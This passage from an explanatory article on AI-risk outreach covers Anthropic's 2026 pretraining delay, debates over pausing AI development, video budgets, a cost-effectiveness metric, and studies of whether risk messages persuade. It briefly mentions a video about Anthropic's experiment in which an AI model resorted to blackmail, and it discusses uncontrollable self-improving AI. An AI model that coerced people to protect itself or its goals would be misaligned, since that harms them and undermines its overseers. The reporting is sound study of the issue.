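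Anthropic then went further, though no accident had prompted it. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models.

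Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. In Lifland's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are a few months away, but Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does much of the progress that leads to dangerous AI.

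A short waiting period may matter more than a single postponement because it applies again to each new model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

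Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is thin evidence, but it suggests that a company can slow down alone for a short time and lose almost nothing. The table leaves this out because it gives companies only two choices, whereas real companies can slow down a little without losing their place. A narrower version of the hosts' claim still holds: no leading company has stopped for long enough to let its rivals pass it.

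### The case against a pause

Amodei wants a slower pace but opposes a pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that people can build it safely, and that its benefits are too great to put off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay would lead to many deaths.

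Other critics distrust the companies that call for restraint. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. A leader would benefit from a freeze that keeps everyone in their current positions. This is a good reason for governments to write and enforce the rules, but a weak reason to reject a slowdown.

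Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback answers part of the objection about authoritarian states, since the pause would end if China kept racing. But China could still use the months of negotiation to catch up.

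The creator replies that nationality stops mattering once AI systems can improve themselves. The table's 90 points for racing alone then don't exist, because the AI wins, rather than the company or country that built it. For someone who accepts that, "China will get there first" is a reason to negotiate with China rather than to hurry. But the reply assumes that developers can't control such a system, which Amodei disputes, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a careful developer would be able to control it.

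It also doesn't address the harm of delaying cures. The creator takes the medical benefits seriously and admits to using AI for medical advice, but hasn't said on the show how many years of delay would be worth it. On local opposition to data centres, the creator has argued that the people who bear the burden on electricity, water and land don't receive the profits. Shapira concedes that holding back in the United States while China does not is somewhat inconsistent, but thinks an imperfect slowdown is better than none. The AI Risk Network ended its notes on the Davos episode by asking viewers whether AI development should stop even if others refuse.

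## Audience, reception and place in public outreach

People who already worry about extinction from AI recommend Lethal Intelligence warmly, but almost nobody else seems to have reviewed it. Shapira repeated his praise of the Guide below *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, his debate with a political writer who finds the arguments for doom unconvincing. He now co-hosts *Warning Shots* with the Guide's creator, but he began recommending the Guide about eight months before that show started, so his praise isn't only cross-promotion. The AI Risk Network also links to the channel, but as a credit for one of the hosts, under "Follow our hosts" in its notes to *NVIDIA's CEO Says AGI Is "Biblical"*.

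AISafety.com has less of a stake in the channel. Its *Media channels* directory, last updated on March 11, 2026, describes Robert Miles's channel as the most popular in AI safety education and AI in Context's stories as thoroughly researched. The entry for Lethal Intelligence contains no such praise. The editors evidently thought the channel worth listing among dozens of others, but they didn't rate its accuracy or how well newcomers follow it.

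Independent reviews and detailed criticism of the Guide are hard to find, but the response to a similar video suggests what they might cover. In March 2026 AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, released a film about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced the film in *New Video*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. One commenter liked the film and admired its production, but thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on viewers. Another, who also liked it, couldn't tell why the fictional AI was doing what it did. That confusion would be a serious problem in any introduction to the subject, because viewers who miss the AI's reasons are left with a story about an evil machine.

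### Budgets and audiences

AI in Context makes presenter-led documentaries. Its first video cost about $126,000, including staff time, according to Abramovitch and Chen (2025) in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. By March 2026 the video had passed 10 million views, so each view cost a little over a cent. The channel's second video, about Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, had passed 3 million.

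Rational Animations is closer to the Guide in format. It told Abramovitch that it had spent $4,395,132, more than all the other channels in the comparison combined. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, put the cost of all his videos up to September 2025 at $200,000, half of it for a year of his own time. By April 2026 he had more than 300,000 subscribers.

Lethal Intelligence covers much the same ground as these channels, but without its costs and total viewing time there is no way to tell whether it reaches people more cheaply. Reach can also depend on a video's title, not just on money or the quality of the argument. Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, it went on to get 10 million views. The episode shows how strongly YouTube rewards creators for choosing the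 most frightening claim that is still true.

### Recruiting creators

Spartz told that story at an event for creators in Berkeley, the opening scene of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The event marked the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Some had previously made videos about romance novels or climate change. Shapira (2026) had given the fellows a talk in February on communicating AI risk, including how to handle hate and criticism.

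The case for recruiting creators is that they reach a much larger audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established YouTuber got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects since 2025, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

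Lethal Intelligence built its own audience, which is slower than hiring presenters who already have one but gives it more control over the message. A hired presenter may not believe the message. ControlAI sponsored an episode on Hank Green's science channel, for example, but Green told a newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Some critics object to the campaign as a whole. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory rhetoric for a firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Both men have an interest in lighter regulation. Lehane's claim also needs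 evidence of the attacker's motive. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which suggests a link but doesn't show that the book caused the attack.

Other objections come from people who want more restraint on AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worries that many AI safety advocates are too friendly with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks that funding for the opposing camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

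None of these critics mentions Lethal Intelligence in the article, and the article doesn't connect the channel with any of this funding. Shapira's talk shows only that one of the creator's co-hosts has helped with the recruitment.

### What a dollar of video buys

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, which is to publish cost-effectiveness estimates that donors can check and change. They started with YouTube because its figures are relatively easy to collect. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

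**views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message**

The first three terms give the viewer minutes, each of which is one minute of video watched by one person. The other three are judgements:

- *Audience quality* is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and higher for people with more influence or relevant talent. It can in principle run into the millions, but normally lies between 0.1 and 100.
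- *Fidelity* measures how well the video conveys an important message, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1.
- *Alignment of message* runs from 1, for exactly what the donor wants viewers to hear, to −1 for its opposite. Donors who most want viewers to change careers might give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

A hypothetical 30-minute video that cost $20,000 and got 100,000 views, with the average viewer watching 33% of it, would produce 990,000 viewer minutes, or 49.5 per dollar. With an audience quality of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and full alignment, it would score 99 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels score roughly 150 to 300. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

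Lethal Intelligence was apparently not in the study, since it isn't among the ten projects that a commenter, Michael Dickens, re-ranked using the spreadsheet. The AI Risk Network ranked sixth, at about 8 views per dollar. *Warning Shots* had been running for only about a month by then, so this figure mostly reflects the network's other programmes and can't be used as a score for Lethal Intelligence.

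### Objections to the study

Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and TikTok clips about AI safety, had the most detailed objections. He also had a personal stake, since the study had scored his work poorly. Where creators supplied no data, Abramovitch had assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. Trazzi's most viewed podcasts averaged only 12%, so he thought the podcast figures were about three times too high. At 12%, the invented video would fall from 49.5 viewer minutes per dollar to 18. Abramovitch replied that he had started to estimate the share watched from a video's length, but stopped once creators began sending him their real numbers. The objection still applies to creators who sent none.

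Robert Miles, whom the study treats as the standard for the field, reported a bigger problem with his own figures. He thought the study had overstated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that together these errors made him look at least 12 times less cost-effective than he was. Chen explained that the cost estimate was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which may justify part of the higher funding figure but does not address the missing videos.

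The weights are harder to correct because they are judgments. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7. The study rated the quality of Miles's audience at 12 and Rational Animations' at 4, largely because everyone Abramovitch asked to name an AI safety YouTuber mentioned Miles. He asked about 50 people, mostly at a San Francisco venue and a social event, and accepted that this biased the sample toward people close to AI safety. Changing the invented video's audience quality from 4 to 12 would raise its score from 99 to 297, moving it from below the range for good channels to the top of that range.

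Both authors invited readers to enter their own weights, and Chen said he didn't expect people to agree on quality. The invitation is fair, but the published ranking still largely reflects two people's preferences. The ranking could also put an introductory channel at a disadvantage, because insiders are unlikely to credit the Guide with their careers if it mainly reaches people who have never heard the argument.

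The most important objection is that people can watch a video without acting on it. The main example in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) is a video by Siliconversations, a channel of stick-figure explainers, that urged viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, led to far fewer emails. At the Siliconversations rate, it would have led to 35,000. Trazzi therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

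Abramovitch agrees that the goal is action and that viewing time is an imperfect proxy for it. He argues that people rarely act on a one-minute clip and often need one to three years of contact with a set of ideas before they change careers. Trazzi concedes that counting immediate actions would miss such slow effects. Emails are also the easiest kind of action to count, and 2,000 of them may matter less than a handful of new researchers. Still, if a video doesn't call for a specific action, its makers have little way to tell whether it worked. Messinger and Floyd thought their earlier videos could have been clearer about next steps, and built a new web page for the third. The Guide's success is similarly hard to judge, since it isn't clear what viewers are supposed to do after watching it.

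### Do the messages change minds?

The closest recent test, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed people before and after a live Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

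Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This is roughly what one would hope for from an introduction, but the evidence is weak. The study had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the topic. Even the newcomers started with estimates about as high as everyone else's, so they weren't typical of the public. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question.

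Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found a less encouraging result with a larger sample. They showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last overall. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

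The method forces people to choose between messages, so the lowest-scoring theme could still persuade many of them. It also records what people expect to do rather than what they do. A further problem for a channel about extinction is that someone who signs a petition because of a message about jobs may want retraining or unemployment pay, neither of which would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The result supports starting with jobs more than it supports leaving extinction out. *Warning Shots* often starts with stories about layoffs or children, whereas the Guide is an introduction to the theme that scored worst.

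Opinion changes measured right after a message may also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments on other topics, in which human persuaders initially moved opinion by 7.3 percentage points. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, only 0.4 points remained, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect of AI persuaders fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the Harvard audience's views faded at either rate, the six-point rise would shrink to less than one point.

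The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns through traditional media, reported a more lasting effect in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's study. In the group's own surveys, an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing one of its media items, counting only changes that persisted. The group was measuring its own work, and its surveys used different questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Repetition may also help. Trazzi says he fully took in the scenario *AI 2027* only after an interview, the original text and several videos. A weekly show like *Warning Shots* gives regular viewers that kind of repetition, but nobody appears to have tested whether it changes their minds.
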